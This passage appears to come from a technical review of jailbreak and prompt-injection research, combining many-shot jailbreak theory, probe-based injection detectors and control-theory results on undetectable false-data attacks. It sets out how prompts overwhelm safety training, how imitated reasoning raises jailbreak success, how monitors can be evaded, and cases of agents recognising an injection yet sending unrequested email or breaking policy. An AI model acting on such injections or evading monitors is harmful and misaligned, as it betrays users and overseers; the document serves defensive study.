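Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask a more general question: can some prompt bring out any behaviour that a model still has a chance of producing? They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. The bad component has a small share, w, of the total. On average, each sentence it writes favours it over the good component by a log-likelihood ratio of more than D. Then a prompt made of sentences from the bad component raises its log-odds by more than D per sentence, and Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

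(1/D) × [log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences can bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad component's.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments on Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/w) and 5 to 20 for D. If log(1/w) is 20 and D is 10, the bad component starts with a share of about one in 500 million, yet two of its sentences make the odds roughly even. With ε = 0.01 the formula gives 2.6, so three sentences would be enough. In one experiment, a safety-trained Llama 2 model switched to bad behaviour after about three sentences. But nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used that instead. The behaviours they tested, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, may also be easier to bring out than help with a crime.

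The theorem assumes that the bad behaviour has a nonzero probability, and ordinary safety training makes a behaviour rare without removing it. Under slightly stronger assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that a protective system prompt only lengthens the attack, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Keeping the best of several replies helps even less, because the extra length grows only with the logarithm of the number of replies. In a conversation, the model's refusals become evidence for the good component, so an attacker has to write more than in a single prompt. The feedback from the model's own replies that sustains a changed persona can therefore also help preserve the original one.

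### Starting odds or the weight of each example

Safety training could lower the starting odds of bad behaviour, b, or it could make each bad example count for less. In the illustration above, changing b from −6 to −12 makes the bad behaviour about 400 times rarer when the prompt has no examples. A developer who tested only ordinary requests would see a large improvement, but the tipping point moves only from 36 examples to 144.

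An attacker with a long context window can easily supply the extra examples. At about 125 tokens per example, a million-token window holds 8,000 of them. To keep the tipping point above that number, b would have to be below −89, which is a probability of about one in 10^38. Halving γ moves the tipping point to 144, the same as doubling b. Making later examples lose weight faster raises it much more, to 1,296 with α = 0.75 instead of 0.5.

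Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary safety training lowers the starting odds of a harmful reply. Anil and colleagues tracked models through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. Both made a harmful reply less likely at the start but didn't reduce s, the speed at which the model learns from examples in the prompt. Training on the attack itself, with prompts of up to ten examples, had the same result. Arora and colleagues found something similar when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. That training reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but the behaviour returned with enough examples.

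Safety training might even increase the effect of each example. Wolf and colleagues estimated that D was about five times larger in a safety-trained model than in one without such training, possibly because a bad sentence is stronger evidence of bad behaviour for a model trained to separate good behaviour from bad. They present this only as a conjecture, based on two behaviours.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) provide the best evidence that training can reduce the weight a model gives to examples in its prompt. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 training examples, which included many-shot attacks ending in a proper reply, ordinary conversations and some harmless pattern-learning tasks. Half of the attacks used invented role tags, because an attacker would need these if a service stripped the real ones from users' messages.

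The fine-tuned model resisted nearly all of the attacks. After 48 bad examples, it gave acceptable replies to 98% of one set of harmful questions, up from about 55% before fine-tuning. On a task where the examples showed an assistant insulting its user, the share of acceptable replies rose from 3–4% to at least 97%. The learning curve also became much flatter, and on some datasets it became completely flat. The model still learned a harmless task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer innocent requests. In long everyday conversations, though, the AI judges preferred the original model's replies.

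Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked because it included the invented tags. That may be right, but their training attacks were also much longer than those of Anil and colleagues, with up to 65 examples instead of ten. Their test attacks had at most 48 examples, so they were no longer than those in training, and the model's context window of 8,192 tokens left little room for more. On one dataset the slope stayed negative, and they estimate that the defence would start to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which already fit in many models' context windows in 2023.

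They also tried activation steering as a defence, using vectors meant to help the model distinguish its own words from the user's. The steering was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted normal learning from examples. Bigelow and colleagues could move a tipping point by steering towards or away from a known persona, but that doesn't give a defender a vector for marking text as written by someone else.

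### Examples on the defender's side

A defender can add examples of refusals too. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, only the number of examples on each side matters, so one refusal should cancel about one harmful reply wherever it appears in the prompt. A service facing hundreds of harmful examples would need hundreds of refusals.

Experiments contradict this. When Anil and colleagues placed refusals before an attack with 205 examples, its success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. A written warning placed both before and after the attack cut the rate to 2%. Those defences differ in wording as well as position, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that text at the end can have a strong effect. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, they added one harmful question and its refusal after the attacker's final request, which substantially reduced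 the success of many-shot attacks on four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect as a form of fine-tuning, not as a response to evidence. As they increased the number of harmful examples from 1 to 16, the activations for a fixed harmful request moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the one typical of harmless requests. They argue that each example acts like a small training step, and that a refusal acts like a large step in the opposite direction because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region. The argument is an approximation that assumes small steps. It also can't literally apply to the request's own activations, because these models process text from left to right and later text can't change what they have already computed. A refusal added after the request must therefore work by affecting what follows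 it.

Even examples of safe behaviour can make a model easier to jailbreak. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of protective system prompt. A role prompt tells the model it is a safe assistant, while a task prompt tells it its task is to give safe answers. The researchers added three examples to each prompt, either harmless questions with answers or harmful questions with refusals, and then tried six known jailbreaks.

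With Qwen-7B-Chat, adding refusals to the role prompt raised the share of safe replies from 94.6% to 99.1%. Adding harmless examples to the task prompt lowered the share from 96.5% to 75.3%, and adding refusals lowered it to 82.9%. If the model simply added up evidence, refusals should have made it safer with the task prompt too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task instruction.

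These figures come from one set of harmful requests, and the contrast is weaker across all four datasets. On average, the examples reduced safety by 0.6 to 0.9 points even with the role prompt, and by 3 to 4 points with the task prompt. Results also varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode became less safe with every combination of prompt and examples. With the role prompt, its share of safe replies fell from 90.8% to 77.6% when the examples showed refusals.

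So the formula works best for the case it was tested on, a long run of similar examples that all point the same way, as in a many-shot attack. A defence that mixes instructions, refusals and ordinary conversation is a different case, so a developer would have to test it directly.

### Many examples from one source

A hundred examples written by one attacker are like a hundred readings from one tampered thermometer. The examples agree because one person controls them all, so the hundredth should barely change what an observer believes. Fawzi and colleagues count corrupted sensors, regardless of how many readings each one sends. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, N is the number of examples, and there is no term for who wrote them.

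Role tags could in principle supply that information, but they didn't stop evidence from accumulating in the experiments of Anil and colleagues. Swapping the user and assistant tags, translating the dialogue or replacing the tags with "Question" and "Answer" changed the starting level of the curve but left its slope almost the same. Invented tags worked better for Ackerman and Panickssery. Forcing the attacker to use them stopped the jailbreaks on three of four datasets without any fine-tuning. They suspect this was partly because their small model didn't understand the unfamiliar tags, in which case the tags would protect a more capable model less.

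Even with the discount for later examples, enough examples will overcome any starting odds, because N^(1−α) keeps growing as long as α is below 1. Control engineers have estimators that cap the influence of each source. If one source could add at most 4 to the log-odds in the illustration above, the probability of the bad persona would never exceed 12%, even after a million examples. The formula that fits these language models has no such cap.

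## When an attack succeeds, has the model's estimate gone wrong?

A heater can switch off in a cold room because a forged reading has made the filter's temperature estimate wrong, or because a faulty controller ignores a correct estimate. A better thermometer helps only in the first case. Likewise, a language model that follows a command hidden in a web page may have wrongly attributed the command to its user, which resembles a filter's error when its measurements are false. It may also have correctly attributed the command to someone else and followed it anyway, in which case the comparison with false measurements doesn't apply.

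A failed attack is just as ambiguous. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes *principled rejection*, where the agent's reasoning identifies the injected instruction as illegitimate, from *incidental bypass*, where the agent ignores the instruction because it doesn't fit the current task. An agent halfway through another task may ignore an injected order to forward emails without recognizing that a stranger wrote it. Success rates therefore can't show whether the model's estimate was right. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's reasoning or activations.

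### Who the model takes to be speaking

Ye and colleagues trained a probe on identical web text under five different tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), so that only the tag differed between versions. In ordinary conversations, users' messages carry user tags and also sound like users. A probe trained on them might learn either feature, so it couldn't show how a model identifies a speaker. For each token, Ye and colleagues' probe gives a probability for each role.

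The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes, produced with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning on average with the correct tags, and 83% without any tags. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The probe had learned only about tags, yet it responded to style, which suggests that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

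Ye and colleagues also tested 200 conversations on four models. When they placed users' messages inside tool tags, where an injected command would be, the messages still scored 76–88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output. The later a token came in a system prompt, the lower it scored as system text, which may be why models follow long system prompts less reliably.

This confusion predicts whether the model will obey. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The attack worked 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. This score could be measured before the agent produced any tokens. In 626 attempted jailbreaks that imitated a model's own reasoning, the success rate rose from 9% to 90% as the imitation scored higher as reasoning.

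The researchers also reworded the imitations in plainer language while keeping the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). A model that took the text for a stranger's argument would presumably have found the absurd versions less convincing. But the style might trigger obedience directly, without a mistaken estimate, and the probe can't rule that out.

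In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) looked for signs that an agent represents its own next action as forbidden. They built pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, such as a line of company policy, which decides whether an action is authorised. They then applied a linear probe to the agent's activations just before each action. The probe's *AUROC* was 0.94. This is the chance that it scores a random violation above a random permitted action, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect probe would give 1.

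They then tried the same probe on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 10% of ordinary actions, the probe flagged only 7% of gpt-oss-20b's injected actions. It flagged 9% of those by Google's Gemma 4, even when the prompt warned against obeying instructions in tool results. gpt-oss-20b's reasoning included any cause for doubt before only 2% of its injected actions. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the agents mistook the injected text for their user's request and so represented the action as authorised.

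The probe might instead have failed because AgentDojo's tasks were unfamiliar. After the researchers refitted it on 29 of those tasks, it flagged 88–89% of injected actions at the same false-alarm rate. The activations therefore differed when an agent was following an injection, but the difference didn't resemble the one seen when an agent knowingly breaks a rule.

Supplying a missing fact can be enough to stop an agent from breaking a rule. Fayyazi and colleagues replayed 99 moments at which older commercial models, acting as an airline's customer-service agents, had broken the airline's rules. gpt-oss continued the violation 40% of the time and Gemma 4 15%. When the replayed history also contained a truthful answer that the action wasn't allowed, neither model continued it. The test involved no attacker, but it suggests that a correct estimate often leads to a correct decision.

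### Noticing an attack and obeying it anyway

An attack can succeed without the model's estimate going wrong. In the paired tasks, agents that had already read the deciding fact and had not been deceived still took the forbidden action in 2–13% of episodes, depending on the model.

The same thing can happen under attack. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They trained each probe to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, using the activations just before the agent's next turn. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, tasks and system prompts absent from training.

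The researchers then took 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, had just received an injection that the probe detected. They had another model, GPT-5.4, read the reasoning and the action in each turn:

| What happened in the turn | Share |
|---|---|
| The reasoning recognised the risk, but the action wasn't defensive | 47.0% |
| The reasoning didn't mention the risk | 30.9% |
| The reasoning recognised the risk and the action was safe | 22.1% |

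When the model's reasoning identified the risk, the model still acted unsafely about two times in three. This can't be taken as a general failure rate because the turns came from one small model under some of the hardest attacks in the study, and the judge saw only one turn at a time.

Comparing models supports the same conclusion. Across the wider set of tests, Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's goal in 24.1% of the runs where it encountered an injection, while the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 did so in 0.4%. Yet the probes detected injections about equally well in both models, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.95. The larger model probably resists attacks better because of how it uses the information.

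Dong and colleagues call this a *knowledge–action gap* and tried to close it. Whenever the probe detected an injection, their software began the model's reasoning with a short statement that the model had just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. On difficult tasks, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. They take the result as evidence for the gap. But the added statement also identifies the text's source, so it could equally have worked by correcting a wrong estimate.

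The attacks that still worked are more revealing, because one of them is hard to explain by a false estimate. The user had asked for the best-rated French restaurant in Paris that opens on Sundays. The model's reasoning began with the warning, restated the user's request and settled on a restaurant. The model then sent an email the user had not asked for.

Reasoning also affects when an agent makes its choice. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measures how much of the variation in outcomes is already fixed when an agent reads an injection. Switching on reasoning lowered that share by 0.24. The agent discussed the injection early in most runs where it obeyed, but also in nearly half of those where it resisted, so an early mention shows only that the agent noticed something. The paper suggests that when injected text poses as the user, the agent sees two apparently legitimate requests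 from one person and has to weigh them, though it doesn't test this explanation directly.

If that is right, an agent can notice an injection and still be wrong about who wrote it. Dong and colleagues tested which of 128 statements best matched their probes' scores, by measuring how far each model favoured a statement over its opposite. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, and the statement that there was a risk of prompt injection came fourth. A directive in a tool output can be legitimate, for instance when a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list saved in a file. Some of the "knowledge" in the gap may therefore be only that an instruction has arrived, without any recognition that it came from a stranger.

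The top-ranked statements for the three models that resisted attacks best were about injected instructions influencing the model's own next step. The two smallest of the eight models had no such statement at the top. This is only a correlation across eight models, but it fits the idea that information about an attack helps most when it is tied to the choice of action.

### What the tokens give away

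The simplest monitor a company could use to catch these failures reads text. However, the observability theorem of Liu and colleagues doesn't hold when part of the prompt is hidden. To measure the size of the problem, they gave two older models, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, 100 different one-token hidden prompts and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text contained about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for Llama 2.

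They also constructed a hidden prompt that made Llama 2 begin its answer exactly as it would have with a harmless prompt, then add a link to a website. Until the link appeared, only someone who could see the hidden prompt, such as the service's operator, could have told which prompt the model had been given.

Knowing every token isn't enough to work out the model's estimate. In the heated room, how far a reading of 22 degrees moved the estimate depended on the thermometer noise level set in the filter. To recover the estimate, an engineer needs the filter's settings as well as a complete log of the readings.

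Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction between the tokens, which exist whether or not a model reads them, and the activations that a particular model computes from them. The operator has the weights and can recompute every activation exactly. But the activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers, so the operator uses a probe to try to find where they represent the probability that the user wrote a passage.

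No probe can recover information that never reached the model, as Fayyazi and colleagues prove for their paired tasks. Until the deciding fact appears, the authorised and unauthorised versions of a task give the agent the same context, so its activations have the same distribution. A monitor that relies only on these activations can do no better than chance, and in the experiments the AUROC was 0.48–0.51. The researchers conclude that a monitor has to fetch the missing fact from somewhere else before the agent acts.

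### Detecting an attack and predicting obedience

Several detectors look for prompt injection inside a model, but they measure different things. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Sarthak Gupta and Priyanka Tembey of the security company Operant AI compared five of them on one version each of Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4:

- **Attention shift** measures how far attention moves from the trusted instruction to the untrusted text.
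- **Role confusion** measures how strongly the untrusted text resembles system text, using probes like those of Ye and colleagues.
- **Exposure** is the probe of Dong and colleagues.
- **Attack concepts** uses a method that translates activations into words, and looks for words related to attacks.
- **Injection presence** is a probe trained to separate injected prompts from clean ones.

Each model received 2,000 prompts with injections and 1,000 without. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each reply had materially followed the injected instruction. They then calculated the AUROC separately for attacks that the model obeyed and attacks that it resisted, against the same harmless prompts:

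| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, resisted | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shift | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Attack concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Injection presence | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The injection-presence probe was best at detecting attacks that failed. Blatant attacks are easy to recognise and easy to refuse, so a developer who tested this probe on all attacks together could get a high score from the ones that failed. On Gemma, the attack-concept signal performed close to chance on the attacks that succeeded.

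Attention shift did best on successful attacks. A model has to use an instruction to follow it, so this signal comes close to measuring obedience. That makes it useful for an alarm, but it can't distinguish a fooled model from one that recognised the attack and complied. Role confusion bears more directly on the estimate. It was higher for successful attacks on both models, as we would expect if confusing roles helps attacks succeed, although the difference on Gemma was small.

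The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers adapted the detectors to a single prompt format, which may have favoured some detectors over others, and they replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked. Successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording or length. However, they cite a similar result from BASIS, a detector that other researchers tested on six models. Its injection probe separated injected prompts from clean ones perfectly, but predicted which injections would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on the injections' outcomes reached 0.953.

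### When a probe learns the wrong thing

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a probe has learned what its makers intended. If all the injected examples come from one collection and all the clean ones from another, a probe can succeed by telling the collections apart. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* describes work by Max Fomin in which probes had learned to do this and performed much worse on collections left out of training. It also cites a case in which the text's length, position or visual appearance could explain a probe's nearly perfect score.

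More varied training data helps probes generalize to unfamiliar attacks. Dong and colleagues found that probes trained on small samples did much better on familiar attacks than on unfamiliar ones, but that the gap narrowed as the samples grew. With 256 examples, a probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.909 on the strictest test. Probes trained on English also worked on Chinese, and vice versa, so they can't have relied only on particular English words.

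Deliberate evasion is a harder test for the probes. Dong and colleagues used a language model to rewrite injections until the injections fooled the agent, and their probes still detected almost all of them. But the rewriting did not target the probes. Fayyazi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker who optimises against a monitor can make a model's activations look harmless.

### Explanations that need no false estimate

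Some explanations of jailbreaks don't mention what the model infers at all. One is that training pulls a model in two directions, towards being helpful and towards being harmless, and a jailbreak exploits the conflict. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, locate a conflict of this kind in the standard formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback. That training rewards replies that people prefer, but it also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier self, so that it stays useful. The best solution to this compromise has a simple form:

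new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and a harmful reply earns 10 points less than a refusal, training divides the odds of the harmful reply relative to the refusal by about 22,000, but never reduces them to zero. This is the same as subtracting 10 from the log-odds. If training subtracts the same amount whatever the prompt contains, examples in the prompt keep their original weight. That would explain why Anil and colleagues found that safety training lowers the starting odds of harmful replies but doesn't make a model learn more slowly from harmful examples.

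Su and colleagues propose a change to the penalty. For a harmful request, they compare the new model's answer with the answer the old model gives when a reminder to behave ethically is added to the request. Across a standard set of attacks, the average success rate fell from 42% to 37%, so the original penalty seems to be only part of the problem.

They also give a statistical argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable. They divide a prompt into a *concept*, such as a dangerous procedure, and a *query*, which is the way of asking about it. The attacker keeps the concept and changes the query. If a model could give n different answers, and a change of query can move its probabilities a distance of up to ε towards the harmful ones, then the chance that a jailbreak exists is at least

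1 − k × [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a is larger when more of the possible answers are harmful, and k measures how tightly training has concentrated models in the safe region. The chance is over the different models that the training process might have produced.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = −5, n − 1 = 10,000 and k = 1. If ε is 0.05, the expression in the round brackets is zero and the chance is at least one half. If ε is 0.1, the chance is almost 1. Small changes of wording can therefore be enough when a model has many possible answers. But if k is 2 and ε is 0.05, the formula's minimum chance is zero, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees little about attacks on a model that training has made very safe, unless the attacker can move its probabilities a long way. It also assumes that the attacker can move them and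 doesn't explain where that ability comes from. A mistaken estimate could be one source.

A related argument starts from the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens, and the model must either comply with or refuse each one. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so it would be surprising if the model made the right decision on all the rest. This is a good reason to expect some failures, but it doesn't predict which prompts will fail or explain why an argument in a prompt should lose most of its power when someone rewords it in a plainer style, which role confusion does predict.

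The explanations also overlap. Ye and colleagues suggest that roles exist to keep competing objectives apart. For example, reasoning has to be free to explore and make mistakes, while an answer should be brief and correct. Similarly, a model should follow a user's instructions but use a tool's output only as information. On this account, when a model confuses the roles, its false estimate of the source brings the objectives back into conflict.

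When a user openly asks for something dangerous, the model has no reason to misjudge who is asking, and its estimate of the request's purpose may be accurate. If the user can still persuade the model to help, competing objectives explain the failure more simply than a false measurement does.

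## Which false measurements can no detector see?

An alarm could catch the forged reading of 30 degrees in the heated room because the reading left a residual of 10. An attacker who knows how the alarm works can choose readings that leave a smaller residual, or none at all. For linear systems, control engineers have worked out exactly when an attack can escape every possible detector. Part of their answer also applies to prompts.

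### Forged readings that agree with one another

A power grid's control centre collects readings from hundreds of meters and uses them to estimate the grid's state. In the simplest model, the state consists of the voltage angle at each *bus*, a junction where lines, generators and customers connect. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, a paper whose first version appeared in 2009, describe the readings by the equation

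z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n state variables and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H gives the effect of each state variable on each meter's reading. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine H.

There are more meters than state variables, so the readings overlap and should agree. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings z, then calculates what the meters should have read if x̂ were right, Hx̂. The differences, z − Hx̂, are called residuals. The alarm sounds if their *norm*, ‖z − Hx̂‖, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, is above a threshold.

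Suppose three equally good sensors measure one quantity, whose true value is 10, and ignore noise for the moment. The best fit is then the average of the readings. An attacker adds 3 to some of them:

| Sensors corrupted | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One | 13, 10, 10 | 11 | 2, −1, −1 | 2.45 |
| Two | 13, 13, 10 | 12 | 1, 1, −2 | 2.45 |
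| Three | 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If each sensor's noise had a variance of 1 and the operators accepted a false alarm one time in twenty, the threshold would also be about 2.45, so corrupting one sensor by 3 would be on the edge of detection. Corrupting a second sensor by 3 doubles the error in the estimate without changing the norm. It also gives the uncorrupted sensor the largest residual. An old method for cleaning up grid data discarded the reading with the largest residual and tested again. Here, it would discard the only correct reading and accept the other two. Engineers knew that related errors could mislead them in this way and designed better methods for finding the bad readings. But according to Liu, Ning and Reiter, all of these methods still used the norm to decide whether there were any bad readings.

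With all three sensors corrupted, the norm is zero. The general rule is that an attacker can add any list of errors of the form a = Hc, where c is the error the attacker wants in the estimate. The best-fit formula is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. Replacing z with z + Hc gives

new estimate = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

new residual = z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

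The estimate shifts by c but the residual does not change, so the forged readings will pass the test if the unaltered ones would have, however large c is.

The forged readings equal H(x + c) + e, which is what untampered meters would have sent if the grid's state had been x + c. A more sophisticated test on the same readings therefore wouldn't help unless the engineers had some other reason to think x + c was unlikely.

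The attacker has to alter every meter that c affects. In the example, that means all three sensors. In a real grid, the voltage angle at one bus affects only nearby meters, so most entries of H are zero. In a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, altering 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen state variable. Altering 27 was enough for any variable, if the attacker accepted errors in other variables too. An attacker who only wanted the estimate to be wrong somewhere needed to alter 4, and an ordinary PC found a suitable set in about a tenth of a second.

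Those figures assume that the attacker can choose which meters to compromise. When a random 30% of the meters were compromised, the chance that an undetectable attack existed was about 60%. With any 823 compromised, one always exists, because the remaining 299 meters can't determine 300 unknowns.

The attacker also has to know H. Power companies normally keep it inside their control centres, and it changes whenever a line goes out of service. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The equation is a linear approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice something odd. Liu, Ning and Reiter concluded that the attacks were no immediate threat to real grids.

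### Small errors that add up

Meters are noisy even when no one has tampered with them, so an alarm has to allow some residual, and an attacker can use this allowance. Forged readings that don't quite match Hc will still pass if the mismatch keeps the residual below the alarm's threshold. The threshold limits the damage from a single round of readings, but small errors can accumulate over many rounds.

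In the heated room example, the filter predicts 20 degrees and the residual variance is 8. We also assume that the filter expects the temperature to stay about the same between readings, with enough random variation to keep the gain at 0.5. The attacker makes every reading 2 degrees higher than the filter's latest prediction. The first reading is 22 and moves the estimate to 21, the second is 23 and moves it to 22, and after ten readings the estimate is 30 while the room is still at 20.

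The usual test divides the squared residual by its variance, which gives 4/8 = 0.5 for the forged reading at every step. Genuine readings average 1, and a threshold of 3.84 gives false alarms 5% of the time. Each forged reading therefore looks slightly more normal than an average genuine one.

Hashemi and colleagues call this a *zero-alarm attack*. They point out that a lack of alarms can be suspicious. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a sensor that hasn't been tampered with has only a 0.6% chance of setting off no alarms in 100 readings. Their *hidden attack* triggers alarms at the normal rate instead. It can also do more harm, because the alarm rate doesn't limit how far the readings that trigger alarms exceed the threshold.

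The damage from a zero-alarm attack depends on the system. The drift in the example would level off at 10 degrees if a tenth of any disturbance faded between readings, but when disturbances don't fade, the drift can continue for as long as the attacker likes.

Both attacks get past one particular test, but a detector that kept a record would soon flag a run of residuals that were all exactly +2, since residuals vary without an attack and about half are negative.

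### Detectors that use the whole history

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked which attacks would escape any detector at all. For linear systems without noise, they showed that an attack is undetectable exactly when some normal operation of the system would produce the same output. If y(x, u, t) is the output at time t of a system that starts in state x under attack u, the condition is

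y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) for some starting states x₁ and x₂

A detector is a procedure applied to the output, so it must give the same verdict on identical outputs. It can identify any output that no normal operation could have produced.

When the outputs have to match depends on the detector. A *static monitor* checks the readings at each moment separately, as the residual test on the grid does. A *dynamic monitor* also uses information about how the system changes over time to check whether successive readings are consistent. Static monitors miss every attack on the physical system itself. If someone secretly disconnects a generator, for example, the untampered meters all measure the new state correctly, so their readings are consistent with each other.

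A static monitor can miss false readings from four meters in a 14-bus grid. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a dynamic monitor would detect false readings from any number of meters in the same grid if it also had one trustworthy measurement, the rotor angle of a single generator. The monitor can reconstruct the state of the whole grid from the history of that angle and compare every other reading with the reconstruction. A defender who knows how a system behaves can therefore benefit greatly from protecting a little information.

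Even a dynamic monitor can miss some attacks. For example, if two water tanks stand on one scale, an attacker who pumps water from one to the other changes both levels, but the scale shows the same weight throughout. Engineers call hidden movements like this *zero dynamics* because they have zero effect on the output.

In a simulated grid with three generators, Pasqualetti and colleagues disturbed the loads at two buses so that the second and third generators became unstable while the first, the only one with sensors, ran normally. In a simulated water network, their attacker stole water from a reservoir, falsified one of seven pressure sensors and adjusted a pump to keep the other six readings normal. These are worst cases, in which the attacker knows everything about the system. Such attacks remain possible even when the monitor injects test signals.

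### Stealth and damage

In a noisy system, an attack can make some outputs slightly more likely and others slightly less, so attacks can be more or less stealthy. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) measure stealth by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under attack to its probability in normal operation, averaged over the outputs that the attack produces. It equals the average amount by which one of these outputs raises an ideal detector's log-odds that the system is under attack.

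An attack is *strictly stealthy* if its divergence is zero, which means no detector can do better than a random guess. If the divergence is ε per reading and a detector must catch a fixed share of attacks, its false-alarm probability can fall no faster than about e^(−εk) over k readings. The divergence doesn't depend on which test the defender uses.

Bai and colleagues then work out how much damage an attacker can do at each level of stealth. In their model the sensors are honest and the attacker tampers with the commands, so in the heated room the attacker would have control of the heater. With one sensor, the largest possible mean squared error in the filter's prediction is

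normal squared error + (δ − 1) × residual variance

where δ is the larger solution of δ = 2ε + 1 + log δ. With the room's normal squared error of 4 and residual variance of 8, this gives:

| ε | Readings an ideal detector needs to reduce false alarms to 1 in 22,000 | Largest typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No number is enough | 2.0 degrees |
| 0.01 | About 1,000 | 2.4 degrees |
| 0.25 | About 40 | 3.9 degrees |
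| 1 | About 10 | 5.7 degrees |

The filter's typical error is 2 degrees without any attack, so a strictly stealthy attacker does no damage at all.

Bai and colleagues assume honest sensors and a system without zero dynamics, so any damage eventually shows up in a reading. An attacker who controls enough of the sensors doesn't face this trade-off between damage and stealth, which is why the attacker in the power grid result could shift the estimate as far as they liked without being detected.

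A constant error in one sensor lies between the two cases. Suppose the thermometer starts to read 2 degrees too high. The estimate gradually absorbs the error, so the average residual is 2 for the first reading, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third. In Dong and Teixeira (2026), *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the divergence at each reading is half the squared average residual divided by the variance, so here it falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and then 0.016. After a few readings there is almost nothing left to detect, but the estimate remains 2 degrees too high. The slow drift is riskier for the attacker because it adds 0.25 at every reading, even if the attacker disguises it with normal noise.

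Dong and Teixeira choose the observer's gain with such attacks in mind. Among constant errors that would do a given amount of damage, they look for the one hardest to detect and adjust the gain to make it as detectable as possible. At the moment an attack begins, the ordinary Kalman gain is the best choice, whichever sensors the attacker controls. For later moments, they have to search for a gain numerically.

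### Prompts that an honest user could have sent

The undetectability condition of Pasqualetti and colleagues depends very little on physics, so it also applies to prompts. If an honest user and an attacker send the same text, a monitor that works only from the text can't tell them apart. Reading the model's activations doesn't help, because the model computes them from the text.

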